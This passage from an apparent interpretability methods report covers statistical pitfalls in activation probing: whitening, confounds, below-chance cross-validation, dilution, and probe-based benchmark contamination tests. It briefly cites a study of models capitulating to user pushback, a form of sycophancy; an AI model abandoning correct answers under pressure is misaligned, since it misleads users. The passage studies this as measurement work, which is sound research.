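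The cosine between the plain and whitened directions was 0.54 in Gemma-2 and 0.12 in Mistral. If the whitened direction is what drives behaviour, ablating the plain one removes only 29% of it in Gemma-2 and 1.4% in Mistral. The post recommends using the whitened direction when this cosine is below 0.80, but it tests that threshold on the same data used to choose it.

High accuracy on held-out data makes sampling error a less likely explanation for some of these failures. The post claims an AUROC of at least 0.91 throughout, but its table gives 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral. Whitening doesn't identify the cause either, because sampling error is largest along the directions with the most variation within classes. Removing one of these directions can improve a noisy estimate even without a confound.

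According to the post, a mean difference is optimal for classification only if the classes have identical covariance, but identical covariance isn't sufficient. In the example in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026), the best linear direction is the inverse covariance matrix times the mean difference. This generally differs from the mean difference when variance is uneven, even if both classes share the same covariance.

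Removing information is a different problem from classifying. EleutherAI's *diff in means* explains that neutralising the true mean difference is necessary and sufficient to erase all linear information about a two-class label. This holds even if the mean difference includes a confound. The post's explanation therefore works only if the confound behaves differently in the test prompts, or if the model's behaviour depends on variation within the classes.

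The capitulation study may be confounded by the type of pushback. Each question received each type only once, so every comparison between a flip and a hold also compared two types of pushback. In Qwen-7B, 57% of attention heads in the first layer exceeded their individual shuffled-label thresholds. That layer is too early to represent whether the model will give in, so some of the signal there must come from the wording of the pushback.

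Aamir and Bin Adil also fitted directions separately within each type of pushback. These directions had cosines of 0.28 to 0.81 with the main direction across the eight models, so the main direction is probably not just a detector of pushback type. But this check no longer controlled for the question, and it doesn't show how much of the main direction comes from wording.

### A planted test to separate the explanations

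When ablating a direction has no effect, split-half agreement, which compares estimates of the direction from two halves of the data, can help explain why. Sampling error makes the two estimates disagree, while a stable confound pushes both the same way. High agreement is therefore evidence against sampling error as the explanation. Low agreement shows that the estimate is noisy but doesn't rule out a confound.

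A planted signal can separate the two because the researcher knows the true direction. For the capitulation study, the test would work as follows:

1. Shuffle the outcomes only among episodes with the same type of pushback. Each type keeps its flip rate, so the confound from wording remains.
2. Add a known vector v to every episode now labelled as a flip, fit the direction as before and square its cosine with v.
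3. Repeat with outcomes shuffled across all types, which removes the confound.
4. Run both versions with increasing numbers of questions.

The table shows the expected result for the synthetic case, in which a confound and the planted signal shift the class means equally far apart in perpendicular directions.

| Examples per class | Share of v removed, no confound | Share of v removed, with confound |
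|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| 200 | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 2,048 | 50% | 33% |
| 20,480 | 91% | 48% |
| No sampling error | 100% | 50% |

With 50 examples, the confound makes almost no difference because sampling error accounts for nearly all of the loss. As the number of examples grows, the loss from sampling error disappears but the loss from the confound remains. The test covers only confounds that the researcher has identified and preserved in the shuffle, so it could miss others, such as sentence length.

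A second planted test checks how well ablating an estimated direction removes its effect on behaviour. In a random half of the episodes, the researcher adds a vector during generation that raises the flip rate by a known amount. They estimate the vector's direction from as many questions as the real study used, then ablate the exact vector in one run and the estimate in another. If only ablating the exact vector removes the added flips, a null result from ablating the real study's estimated direction is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

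## Probes that score below chance under cross-validation

Suppose a dataset has ten "yes" examples and ten "no" examples, and the activations carry no information about the labels. A researcher holds out one example at a time and predicts whichever label is more common among the other 19. Holding out a "yes" leaves nine "yes" and ten "no" examples, so the prediction is "no". Holding out a "no" makes the prediction "yes". All 20 predictions are wrong, so accuracy is 0% instead of the 50% expected from random guessing.

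So far we have mostly assumed that a probe scores 50% on average when there is no signal. Cross-validation can lower that average, so a real but weak signal may only raise the score back to 50% and look like a null result.

### How holding out an example shifts the labels

The predictions fail because the held-out example and the training examples come from the same finite pool. Holding out a "yes" lowers the share of "yes" labels among the training examples. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) calculates that, with N examples, this share is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out example is a "yes" than when it is a "no".

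Under leave-one-out cross-validation, holding out a "yes" example leaves a slightly smaller share of "yes" labels in the training set than holding out a "no". A model that outputs this share therefore gives every held-out "yes" a slightly lower score than every held-out "no". The difference is tiny, but AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the model's AUROC is 0. Negating the output raises the AUROC to 1, although the model doesn't use the activations.

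Real probes behave partly like this model because their predictions move towards the average label when the features don't help. Austin and colleagues tested several classifiers on random features and labels. Regularised logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23 under leave-one-out cross-validation, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers each averaged 0.48.

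The score depends heavily on the penalty on large weights. In the same kind of simulation, logistic regression scored 0 with heavy penalties and 0.48 with the lightest one. A researcher who tunes the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation will therefore tend to choose one that is too light, even though a heavier penalty often helps with small samples.

Austin and colleagues also cut 49 public datasets down to 50 examples each. Correcting the label shift raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Several datasets had an AUROC of 0 before the correction, and none had one below 0.4 afterwards.

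Larger folds reduce the effect but don't remove it. With 100 examples held out at a time from a pool of 250 to 300, the model with the minus sign still averaged an AUROC of 0.55 on random labels.

### The same problem in the activations

Giving every fold the same share of each class fixes the label shift, but the activations can produce a similar problem. Let D be the difference between the two class means in the whole pool. With five equal folds, each balanced between the classes, D is a weighted average of the differences in the training and test data:

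D = (4·D_train + D_test)/5, so D_train = (5·D − D_test)/4.

Suppose D is the difference between the two class means over the full dataset, and D_train and D_test are the same difference in the training and held-out data. In five-fold cross-validation with equal folds and the same class balance in each, if D is zero, D_train is −D_test/4. A mean-difference probe then points opposite to the held-out difference in every fold, so averaging over folds can't correct the error.

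D is rarely zero in a random sample. Some samples have an unusually small D and score below chance, while others happen to have a large D and score above it. For independent examples in balanced folds, the within-fold AUROCs average 0.5 over many such samples, but a single study has only one sample. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016) report in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience* that when samples are small and effects weak, the accuracies of cross-validated linear classifiers have an asymmetric distribution and can fall considerably below chance. A blog post about their paper, *classification based hypothesis testing* (2016), argues that such scores indicate poor performance and low power, not "anti-learning".

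Balancing a dataset deliberately sets part of D to zero. For example, a researcher may include as many true statements as false ones about each topic to keep a probe from learning topics instead of truth. If the split then ignores topics, any topic with extra true statements in the training data has extra false ones in the test data. A probe that learns these topic imbalances scores below chance because the dataset was balanced.

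### City statements in a scrambled LLaMA

This appears to have happened in a 2024 discussion of XOR features. The XOR of two yes-or-no features is "yes" when exactly one of them is. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks (2024) asked why language models seem to represent XORs linearly, even when the two features have little to do with each other.

As a control, Marks fitted the same kinds of probe to a "reset" copy of LLaMA-2-13B, made by shuffling the weights within each parameter array. Shuffling destroys what the model had learned about which statements are true, but the activations still depend on the words in the input. Some probes fitted to the reset copy scored well below 50%, and a commenter asked how that was possible.

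The probes used two sets of 1,500 statements each. One set contained true and false statements about which country a city is in, and the other contained negated statements of the same kind. Marks trained an unmodified logistic regression on 80% of each set and tested it on the rest. With 5,120 activations and only 2,400 training statements, the probe could fit accidental patterns.

In the comments, Marks suggested that the probe had learned such patterns from individual words. Suppose ten statements mention India, five of them true, and two of the ten are in the test set. The probability that those two have the same label is 4/9. If both are false, the training data contain five true statements about India and three false ones, so a probe that relies on the word "India" predicts "true" and gets both wrong. If both are true, it predicts "false" and again gets both wrong. Otherwise, the training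 data contain four of each, and a constant guess gets one of the two right. The expected accuracy is 28%.

Negation makes this worse. A statement and its negation mention the same city and country but have opposite labels. When one is in the test set, the other is in the training data 80% of the time. A probe that copied the label of each test statement's partner, and guessed at random when the partner wasn't in the training data, would be 10% accurate. The real probes didn't score this low, but the example shows how far below chance a probe could score on a network that doesn't represent truth.

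Marks then reran the experiment with 10,000 new inputs. Each consisted of text generated by the model, followed by either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, then "true" or "false", then "banana" or "shed". The probes had to identify which option appeared in each of the three positions. Marks used the rerun mainly to check that accuracies far below 50% don't appear with a larger dataset.

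The rerun is consistent with the explanation, but it both enlarged the dataset and stopped using matched statements. A more direct test would keep the city statements and put each one in the same fold as its negation. Each city and country would then appear equally often in true and false training statements, so those words alone would not bias the probe toward either label. If the explanation is right, accuracy on the reset network should return to about 50%.

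A commenter proposed drawing the training and test samples separately, with replacement, from the full dataset, taking 500 training and 100 test statements from each set. A chance imbalance in one sample would then no longer produce the opposite imbalance in the other. But about 28% of the test statements would also appear in the training data, where the probe could memorise them.

### Ordinary sampling error

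Many scores below chance need no special explanation. For example, the 43% accuracy reported earlier for Llama-4-Scout's audience-expertise probe is probably three correct answers out of seven.

*Cross-validation failure* (Varoquaux, 2017) estimates the size of such errors in brain imaging, where researchers fit classifiers to scans much as interpretability researchers fit probes to activations. With about 100 samples, cross-validated accuracy is more than 10 percentage points too high about 5% of the time and more than 10 points too low about as often. For a fixed classifier tested on 100 independent examples, the corresponding margin would be only 7 points.

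Varoquaux took scans of one person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every second session, which made the expected accuracy 50%. He ran almost 50 standard analysis pipelines on the data. Scores ranged from 44% to 52% with all 12 sessions, but some pipelines reached 71% with only four. A researcher free to choose between pipelines could therefore have reported an apparently strong effect.

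*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* found similar scatter under leave-one-out cross-validation. With 20 people per sample, accuracies ranged from 10% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. With 100 people, they ranged from 35% to 81%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the predictions were independent, the standard deviations would be about 11 and 5 points.

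Researchers often compute error bars from the spread of scores across folds. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, such error bars were at best 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to AUROC and also found error bars that were often too narrow, even with well-behaved data and equal folds.

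Reversing the predictions of a probe that scores below chance doesn't make it a useful predictor. *Predicting malaria outbreaks from sea surface temperature variability* explains why. In its below-chance cases, accuracy on the training data was well above 50%, so a forecaster would have had no reason to reverse the predictions based on that data.

### How dilution limits detection

Most of the realistic sentences in the first section's audit contained no demographic information. Hai and Li define the purity α as the share of texts that contain a demographic marker, such as "man" or "woman". In their experiments, they label the remaining, neutral texts at random.

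Their formula for the maximum AUROC comes from comparing a randomly chosen positive example with a randomly chosen negative one. Let s be the separation between the marked classes, adjusted for uneven noise so that it equals ρ when the noise is isotropic. Neutral texts lie halfway between the two classes.

- With probability α², both examples are marked, and the best probe orders them correctly with probability Φ(s/√2).
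- With probability 2α(1 − α), only one is marked. The separation is half as large, and the probability is Φ(s/(2√2)).
- With probability (1 − α)², neither is marked, and the order is a coin toss.

Multiplying the value for each case by its probability and adding the results gives the maximum AUROC, which is approximately ½ + α(2 − α)/2 for large s. If 30% of the texts are marked, even a perfect representation of gender can't produce an AUROC above 0.755.

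Hai and Li tested this on six language models and four attributes (gender, race, religion and age). With every sentence marked, all 24 combinations had an AUROC of 1.000, although the estimated separations ranged from about 8 to 40. With 30% marked and 300 sentences, the AUROCs fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Hai and Li attribute the shortfall from 0.755 to estimating the probe from a finite sample. They didn't isolate that cause, and the shortfall could also come partly from departures from the formula's assumptions, such as neutral texts that don't lie exactly halfway between the classes. More flexible probes usually did worse. Across 72 settings, the median change in AUROC was −0.015 for a small neural network and −0.068 for a kernel classifier.

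Dilution also makes a direction harder to estimate. In the two-cloud model, it shrinks the distance between the class means to α times its original value, which multiplies κ by α². At 30% purity, a mean-difference probe needs about 11 times as many training examples to estimate the direction equally well.

For weak signals, Hai and Li derive an approximate minimum purity for detection with n test examples:

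α* ≈ 2.05 × (z₁ + z₂)/(s√n).

Here z₁ and z₂ depend on the false positive rate and the power, and they add up to 2.49 when the rate is 5% and the power is 80%. Halving the share of marked texts requires about four times as many test examples. The table uses the full formula instead of the approximation.

| Test examples | Share that must be marked, s = 2 | Share that must be marked, very large s |
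|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29% | 16% |
| 300 | 16% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 5% |

The last column shows that a stronger representation can't fully compensate for dilution. These figures are limits for the best possible probe. On synthetic data, fitted probes needed about 2 to 2.5 times the predicted purity because they had to learn the direction from limited training data.

### Why the null needed widening

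The table assumes a fresh test set, where the formula from the first section gives the exact variance of a chance AUROC. Hai and Li instead used five-fold cross-validation, pooled the held-out scores, and averaged the AUROC over five random splits of the same data. To see how this procedure behaves when there is nothing to detect, they ran it on random features unrelated to the labels, 1,000 times in most settings. They kept the paired sentences, the grouping into folds and the probe's penalty the same.

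The average AUROC was within 0.007 of 0.5 in every setting, but its standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the formula's value. A nominal 5% test therefore had a false positive rate of 6.7% to 11.0%. Treating the five splits as independent samples raised the rate to between 22% and 37%.

Most of the extra spread arises because cross-validation counts the same chance similarity twice, as a mean-difference probe on pure noise shows. This probe scores a held-out example by its similarity to the training examples of each class. If two "yes" examples in different folds happen to be similar, each raises the other's score when the other is held out. Counting one similarity twice gives twice the variance of counting two independent ones, or about 1.41 times the standard deviation. Averaging over five random splits reduces this factor to about 1.30, close to the 1.26 and 1.31 that Hai and Li measured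 with 768 features.

Hai and Li multiplied the formula's standard deviation by 1.4, somewhat more than the largest factor they measured. False positive rates then fell to between 1.7% and 4.1%. The change also lowers power, so a study needs almost twice as many examples to keep the same minimum detectable effect. As an alternative, they suggest using a single held-out test set, where the original formula applies.

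The wider null weakens one conclusion from earlier in the report. Under the fresh-test formula, the hallucination-probe scores for GPT-2 Small and Pythia-410M were 3.1 and 4.1 standard deviations above chance. If the factor of 1.4 applies to those five-fold probes, the scores fall to 2.2 and 2.9. Selecting the best layer could raise the thresholds to about 2.6 and 2.9, in which case GPT-2 Small would no longer clearly show a signal and Pythia-410M would be borderline.

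Symmetry doesn't, in general, force the average null AUROC to be exactly 0.5, as Hai and Li also claim it does because flipping the labels flips the probe. Flipping every label reverses the scores but also swaps the two classes, which leaves AUROC unchanged, so an AUROC of 0.23 stays at 0.23, as in Austin and colleagues' simulations. Hai and Li's measured averages are reassuring for their own procedure, where most folds are nearly balanced, but researchers running other studies need to check theirs.

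### Choosing the splits

The label shift disappears if every training set has the same share of each class. Austin and colleagues do this in leave-one-out cross-validation by also removing one random training example from the opposite class to the held-out example. In the opening example, each training set would then contain nine examples of each class. On random data, this correction brought logistic regression back to an AUROC of about 0.5.

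Probes can still score below chance when each fold only approximately matches the dataset's class balance. When 20% of examples were positive, holding out five at a time with one positive in each fold gave an average score of about 0.5. When 10% were positive, a fold of five couldn't match that share exactly, and the average fell below 0.45.

Rescaling each fold's predictions after fitting is unsafe. Austin and colleagues found that it produced AUROCs above 0.8 on random data for a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, when the classes were very uneven. The rescaling used the training labels, so it leaked information about the held-out labels.

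Related examples also need to stay in the same fold. Separating them can lower the score if they have opposite labels, as with a statement and its negation, or raise it if they have the same label, because the probe can use features the group shares. *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses* (Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2018) analyses a related bias in data where each class contains subgroups, such as several recordings from each person. These subgroups can inflate accuracy even without a real difference between the classes, particularly when they are few and differ strongly from one another.

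When splitting the data, Hai and Li keep both sentences of a pair together, along with other sentences built from the same template. Ignoring the templates raised AUROC by at most 0.011. The difference may be small because their design combines the markers with many different contexts. They warn that this is not guaranteed in natural text.

### Shuffling labels without breaking the structure

A permutation null can measure any remaining bias, as long as each shuffle goes through the whole pipeline, including refitting the probe. Varoquaux considers permutation tests a good statistical control, but his rough literature search suggested that only about 15% of brain-decoding studies used them.

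The shuffle has to preserve the relationships between examples. For the city statements, a researcher could randomly swap the labels of each statement and its negation. The two would still have opposite labels, so under the original random split the null distribution would centre below 50%, as it should. Shuffling all the labels freely would break the pairs and move the centre back towards 50%. Compared with that null, a probe on the intact network that scored 50% because of a real signal would look like a failure.

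In the leave-one-out simulations, logistic regression on random data averaged 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so a score of 0.50 would be about two standard deviations above the average for random data. A researcher who compared that score with the theoretical chance level would mistakenly report that the probe had found nothing.

### Planting a dose under the same splits

A planted-signal control then shows how much signal the procedure needs. The researcher keeps the folds and the pairing, shuffles labels within pairs, and adds a known vector to the "yes" member of each pair.

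If the zero-dose average is below 50%, the researcher can regroup the folds and run the same doses again. If the average returns to 50%, the original split was probably the cause. The researcher can then compare the detection curves to see whether regrouping also made weaker signals detectable. It may not have, because the scores could also be more widely spread after regrouping, leaving the study's power no better than before.

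Hai and Li's purity experiments work much like planted-signal controls. They varied purity, the share of marked sentences, from 1% to 100% in samples of 100, 300 and 1,000, and recorded how often the probe detected the attribute. In a related set of 216 measurements at nine purities, the widened null removed 14 detections and left 162. All 14 were at purities of 2%, 5% or 10%, close to the predicted detection limit.

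They also tested the effect of duplicates in a sample by drawing 1,000 marked sentences from a pool of only 680. On pure noise, the standard deviation was 1.92 times the formula's value, and even the widened test gave 12% false positives. Resampling the city statements with replacement, as proposed, could cause the same problem. A correction factor measured on one sampling scheme may not hold for another, so each study needs its own zero-dose runs.

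The purity experiments reduce the number of sentences that carry a signal, but each marked sentence still carries a strong one, with a separation of at least 8. When Hai and Li used a language model to paraphrase the sentences, the separations fell to roughly half or less, and the one for gender in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.3 to 2.8. These results come from one preprint and mostly from templated English sentences. A probe that can find a few strongly marked examples may still miss a property that shifts every activation slightly, so the planted doses should also vary in the length of the added vector.

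## Planted effects in a test for benchmark contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has trained on its test questions, so a high score may reflect memory instead of ability. *Excess Separability*, a preprint by Florian Braun, describes a way to detect contamination by probing a model's activations. Braun checked the method by planting effects of known size in simulated activations, and the method detected moderately strong ones about 80% of the time. It was much less precise on real models, because one of its corrections added noise that the significance test did not account for.

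### Suspect and reference questions

The method compares a suspect set of questions, taken from the benchmark, with a reference set of questions that the researcher believes were absent from the training data. If training on the suspect questions left a trace in the model, a probe on its activations may be able to tell the two sets apart.

But a probe will use any difference between the sets. Some earlier studies compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, which differ in topic and vocabulary. On WikiMIA, a dataset of this kind built from Wikipedia, Braun separated the two sets with about 86% accuracy using a classifier with no access to the audited model. High probe accuracy on WikiMIA is therefore not evidence of memorisation. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* that LLM Dataset Inference, another contamination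 test, gave false positives when the two sets came from different distributions.

Braun's method requires two sets that nobody could tell apart from the text alone. The surest way to get them is to add a random half of a benchmark to the training data and keep the other half as the reference set, but only someone who controls the training can do this. A researcher can also commission matching questions, or compare the training and held-out parts of a single corpus. Most benchmarks have no suitable reference set, so the method can't be used on them.

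In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), two sets from the same corpus pass this kind of check if a blind classifier's AUROC is at most 0.55 or its 95% interval includes 0.5. One comparison passed with an AUROC of 0.544 even though its interval, 0.512 to 0.579, excluded 0.5, so a pass allows for small differences in the text.

Braun records activations at the end of the question, before the model processes the answer. Later activations partly reflect the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Contamination raises the model's accuracy, so a probe on those later activations could separate the sets by detecting which questions the model gets right. Its success would then only reflect the difference in scores that the researcher wanted to explain.

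### From a depth profile to a corrected contrast

Braun fits a ridge probe at every layer and measures its cross-validated accuracy. The depth profile is the list of these accuracies from the first layer to the last. At the embedding layer, the model hasn't yet processed the text, so a probe there can use only surface features such as vocabulary. Any trace of memorisation has to appear in later layers.

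To measure whether accuracy rises with depth, Braun multiplies each layer's accuracy by a weight and adds the results. The weights are negative for early layers and positive for late ones. They sum to zero, so adding the same amount to every layer's accuracy doesn't change the total.

A rising profile doesn't prove memorisation either, because surface differences can become easier to decode in later layers. Braun estimates this effect with a placebo split, which divides the reference set into two groups by a feature of the text, called the surface key. The model has seen neither group, so any rise in the placebo profile must come from surface differences. Braun tries several ways of splitting on the key and keeps the one whose accuracy at the embedding layer is closest to that of the real comparison.

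The recentred contrast subtracts the placebo profile from the real one:

T_adj = Σ w·(A_real − A_placebo), summed over layers.

Here is an invented example with three layers.

| Layer | Weight | Real comparison | Placebo split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −1 | 54% | 54% |
| Middle | 0 | 57% | 56% |
| Last | +1 | 61% | 59% |

The real profile rises by 7 percentage points and the placebo profile by 5, so T_adj is 2 points. Braun compares this value with a permutation null, refitting the probes for every shuffle of the suspect and reference labels.

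### Planting effects in two simulators

Braun tested the procedure on two kinds of synthetic data. Sim-A is close to the two-cloud model from earlier sections, with isotropic Gaussian noise, one surface feature and layers that are independent apart from that feature. Sim-B is more like a real residual stream, in which each layer adds to the previous one. Its variance is uneven, extreme values are more common and several nuisance directions are correlated. The largest principal direction holds 19% of the variance in Sim-B and 2.5% in Sim-A. Even Sim-B is milder than some real models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, where a single coordinate held most of the variance.

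Each simulated study had 200 suspect questions, 400 reference questions, and 12 layers with 96 activations each. Braun ran 40 to 60 studies for most combinations of settings.

The paper calls the size of the planted effect ε but gives no formula for it, so readers can't convert it into the separation ρ. It comes closest to defining ε when it expresses the effect in terms of accuracy, reporting that the test reaches 80% power when the best layer's accuracy is about one to two percentage points above the embedding layer's.

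At ε = 1.5, the test's power was 0.860 in Sim-A and 0.780 in Sim-B, and it reached 1.000 in both by ε = 3. Braun calls the test underpowered below about ε = 1. With so few runs, the two figures at ε = 1.5 have standard errors of roughly 5 or 6 percentage points, so they don't show that power differs between the simulators there.

An effect of one or two points is smaller than the sampling noise at a single layer, where the accuracy of a chance classifier on 400 questions has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The contrast can detect such an effect only by combining evidence from many layers, which works less well when the layers' errors are similar.

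### How each design choice performed

Braun compared each part of the method with a simpler alternative. The table gives false positive rates from simulations without contamination, where a well-calibrated test should have a rate of about 5%.

| Simpler method | False positives | Replacement | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a blind classifier's accuracy and take the best layer | 98.8% | Contrast across layers | 2.5% |
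| Assume that a profile without contamination is flat | 71.7% | Subtract the placebo profile | 5.0% |
| Use a placebo comparison half the size of the real one | 21.7% | Match the sizes | 6.7% |
| Resample the questions and keep the fitted probe | 3.0% to 8.7% | Shuffle the labels and refit | 2.0% to 2.5% |

The first row shows probe-fitting bias in a control. The blind classifier's accuracy fell from 65.2% with 96 features to 60.9% with 400 and 57.0% with 1,200, because the larger sets of features made its direction harder to estimate. With five folds and a separation chosen to match the accuracy at 96 features, the two-cloud formulas predict 60% and 56% for the larger sets, which is fairly close. As the control got worse, the probe seemed to have a larger advantage over it, and the false positive rate rose from 3.0% to 53.0% and then 98.8%. The blind classifier's accuracy cancels out of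 the contrast because the contrast's weights sum to zero.

The second row comes from a version of Sim-A in which surface differences became 50% easier to decode with depth. In Sim-B, accuracy without contamination fell from 75.4% at the embedding layer to 65.7% at the last layer. This drop lowered the uncorrected contrast so much that the test had no power. Subtracting the placebo profile raised power to 0.780, as reported above.

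#### Matching the sample sizes

The placebo comparison needs as many questions as the real one because probe accuracy depends on sample size, by an amount that varies between layers. Suppose a surface difference has a separation of 0.5 at the first layer and 1 at the last, with 96 activations per layer. Under the two-cloud model with five-fold cross-validation, accuracy rises from 54.1% to 63.2% between those layers with 200 questions in each group, but only from 53.1% to 60.7% with 100. Even with no memorisation, subtracting the smaller rise from the larger leaves about 1.4 points, which is as large as the effects the test is meant to detect.

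Braun therefore asks for twice as many reference questions as suspect ones. With 200 suspect and 400 reference questions, both comparisons can have 200 questions on each side. The sample sizes made a difference only in Sim-A, but following the rule takes little effort if the researcher plans for it.

#### Refitting the probe for every shuffle

The last row of the table is the comparison from the first section, which kept the fitted probe and so left out the chance variation in fitting it. Braun also uses the same folds for every shuffle, which preserves the dependence between them.

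Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so Braun can run permutation tests with the matrix shortcut described earlier instead of refitting each probe. Logistic regression doesn't allow this shortcut. With 1,000 questions per set and 2,048 activations, Braun needed 6.5 seconds to build the matrix and 2.4 seconds for 2,000 shuffles. Refitting every probe would have taken an estimated 1.9 hours.

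#### Choosing the surface key

A placebo split works only if its surface key tracks what differs between the suspect and reference sets. Braun measured a power of 0.825 with a key closely related to the simulated surface difference and 0.450 with a loosely related one. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, so Braun concludes that a poor key makes the test less sensitive but not invalid.

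This conclusion probably depends on the simulator. Braun tested poor keys only in Sim-B, where accuracy falls with depth and even the uncorrected contrast gave no false positives, so a useless key couldn't have done much harm. In Sim-A with rising surface decodability, the uncorrected contrast gave false positives up to 71.7% of the time, and a key that missed the surface difference could leave many of them in place.

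### What the simulations missed

Braun then applied the method to two real models in six audits. Both models came from Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile. Placebo profiles varied across layers by 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points when the suspect and reference sets came from the Pile, and by 12.6 and 29.1 points on WikiMIA. Profiles from real models aren't flat, so some correction is necessary.

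Further audits used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. In four of these audits, Braun repeated the placebo split with different random seeds to see how much the correction changed. The correction's standard deviation across seeds was between 1.30 and 1.56 times that of the permutation null, which was supposed to represent all the noise in the test.

The permutation null had missed this because it shuffled the labels in the real comparison but kept the placebo estimate fixed. If the two sources of error are independent, their variances add. Let s be the standard deviation of the permutation null and r the ratio for the correction:

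standard deviation of T_adj = s·√(1 + r²).

For ratios of 1.30 and 1.56, the true standard deviation is 1.64 and 1.85 times the value assumed in the test. Under a normal approximation, a nominal 5% test would then have a false positive rate of 16% to 19%.

The study's only nominally significant result had a p-value of 0.0075, which rose to 0.0745 when Braun included the variance of the correction. The original value implied that such a result would occur by chance in about one in 130 audits, when the true rate was closer to one in 13. Braun therefore reports no detection. The formula gives the same change in p-value for a ratio of about 1.36, which is within the measured range.

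The wider null also reduces power. If the simulations lacked this extra noise, an effect they detected 78% to 86% of the time would be detected only about 37% to 51% of the time. Recovering the original sensitivity would take roughly three times as many questions, which many benchmarks don't have. Zarzecki and colleagues found that another method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, was also underpowered at the size of a typical benchmark.

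Braun attributes the discrepancy to the surface key. In the simulations, the key was the variable that generated the surface differences, but in real text a researcher has only a proxy for whatever differs between two sets of questions. When Braun made the simulated key less accurate, the correction became too noisy in the simulations as well.

Braun now requires researchers to measure how much the correction varies and to widen the null to match. Averaging the placebo profile over many splits could also remove some of the noise, but not all of it, because every split would reuse the same reference questions.

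Zero-dose runs on real activations might have exposed the problem earlier. A researcher could take questions the model had never seen and randomly split them into suspect and reference sets, with a new placebo split for each run. False positive rates of 16% to 19% would be obvious within about 100 runs. The power curve from Sim-A and Sim-B accurately described the simulated data, but it depended on a well-chosen key, which the real text lacked.

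### What the null results exclude

The four Pile audits compared training text with held-out text from GitHub and Wikipedia, for Pythia models with 160 million and 410 million parameters. The blind classifier scored between 49.0% and 52.1%, so the sets were well matched. All four contrasts were negative, with p-values from 0.94 to 1.00. Braun treats the audits as successful negative controls, since Pythia saw most of the Pile about once and earlier tests had also found almost nothing.

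These p-values are suspiciously high. With no effect and a well-calibrated test, they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two models share the same text, so the four audits aren't independent, but even two independent p-values would both reach 0.94 less than once in 200 times. The placebo correction accounts for roughly half of each negative contrast, although well-matched sets should need almost no correction. A real signal would have had to overcome that downward shift to be detected, so these results rule out less than the simulated power curve implies.

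The contaminated models provide a more direct test. Oren and colleagues had added a random subset of test questions from PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical reasoning, to the training data of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They also released the other questions, which gave Braun a randomly chosen reference set. The blind classifier scored between 49.6% and 51.7%, close to chance.

Braun tested two duplication counts, one of them 50 copies of each question, and detected no contamination at either. At 50 copies, the recentred contrast was −0.004 when the probe used the full record (p = 0.77) and +0.0015 when it used only the question. Zhenhua Liu and colleagues had earlier also found little with a different activation probe, which had AUROCs of 0.540 and 0.519 on two other benchmarks that Oren and colleagues had added once and twice.

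The PIQA results count against a strong linear signal that grows with depth and is present at the end of the text. The simulations suggested that the test could reliably detect a rise of one or two accuracy points. With the extra noise, the limit is probably closer to two to four points. The test could miss a nonlinear signal or one at another token. It could also miss a signal that peaks in the middle layers and then fades, because a contrast whose weights rise steadily counts those layers very little.

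Adding questions to the training data is a planted-signal control, with the signal planted in the model. According to Braun, the model demonstrably memorised the questions. The test still detected no contamination, so when a model may have seen a benchmark only once or twice, a null result is very weak evidence that the benchmark is uncontaminated.

The test may have failed because the model memorised the questions without forming a linear signal of familiarity, or because the signal exists but is too weak for the test to detect. Planting a vector in this model's own activations would help distinguish these explanations. If the full procedure reliably found planted effects of about two points, any natural signal of the same shape would have to be smaller than that.

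Even then, an auditor couldn't tell from a limit in accuracy points how many copies of a question the test can detect. To find out, Braun proposes training two Pythia models further on benchmark questions repeated between 0 and 32 times, with a random half of the questions held back. The full programme would take an estimated 100 GPU-hours.

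## Injected signals in tests for added information

A probe that predicts from activations whether a language model's answer is correct may add nothing to simpler measurements. Long answers and low-confidence answers are more often wrong, and both length and confidence can be measured without a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested what hidden states add to these signals early in a model's reasoning. Once the baseline also included the question's difficulty, hidden states added little across questions, although they still separated two answers to the same question.

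The gain measured in a test for added information depends on the baseline. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that leaving some output signals out of the baseline could increase the apparent gain from hidden states while making the combined predictor worse. The measured gain also depends on how well the researcher fits the baseline and the probe, because fitting error can hide a real gain or create a false one.

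### Shrinkage from removing nuisance variables

Nuisance variables predict the target but are not under study. Researchers often remove their influence by residualising the target, which means predicting it from these variables by least squares and keeping only the prediction errors. They then test whether a feature, such as a probe's score, predicts those errors.

Suppose the target is y = βx + Zγ + ε, where x is the tested feature, Z holds p nuisance features for n examples, and ε is noise. In the matrix notation of *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), residualising multiplies y by M = I − Z(ZᵀZ)⁻¹Zᵀ, which leaves βMx + Mε. Regressing this on x gives

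xᵀMy / xᵀx = β × (xᵀMx / xᵀx) + noise ≈ β(1 − p/n) + noise.

M keeps only n − p of the sample's n dimensions. If x is independent of the nuisance features, about 1 − p/n of its squared length lies in the remaining dimensions, so the estimated slope shrinks to about that fraction of its true value. With n = 200 and p = 150, the fraction is a quarter, and a true slope of 0.4 is estimated as about 0.1. This happens even if the nuisance features are random numbers, because least squares uses them to fit part of the signal from x. If they also explain half the variance of x in the population, the estimated slope falls to about an eighth of its true value.

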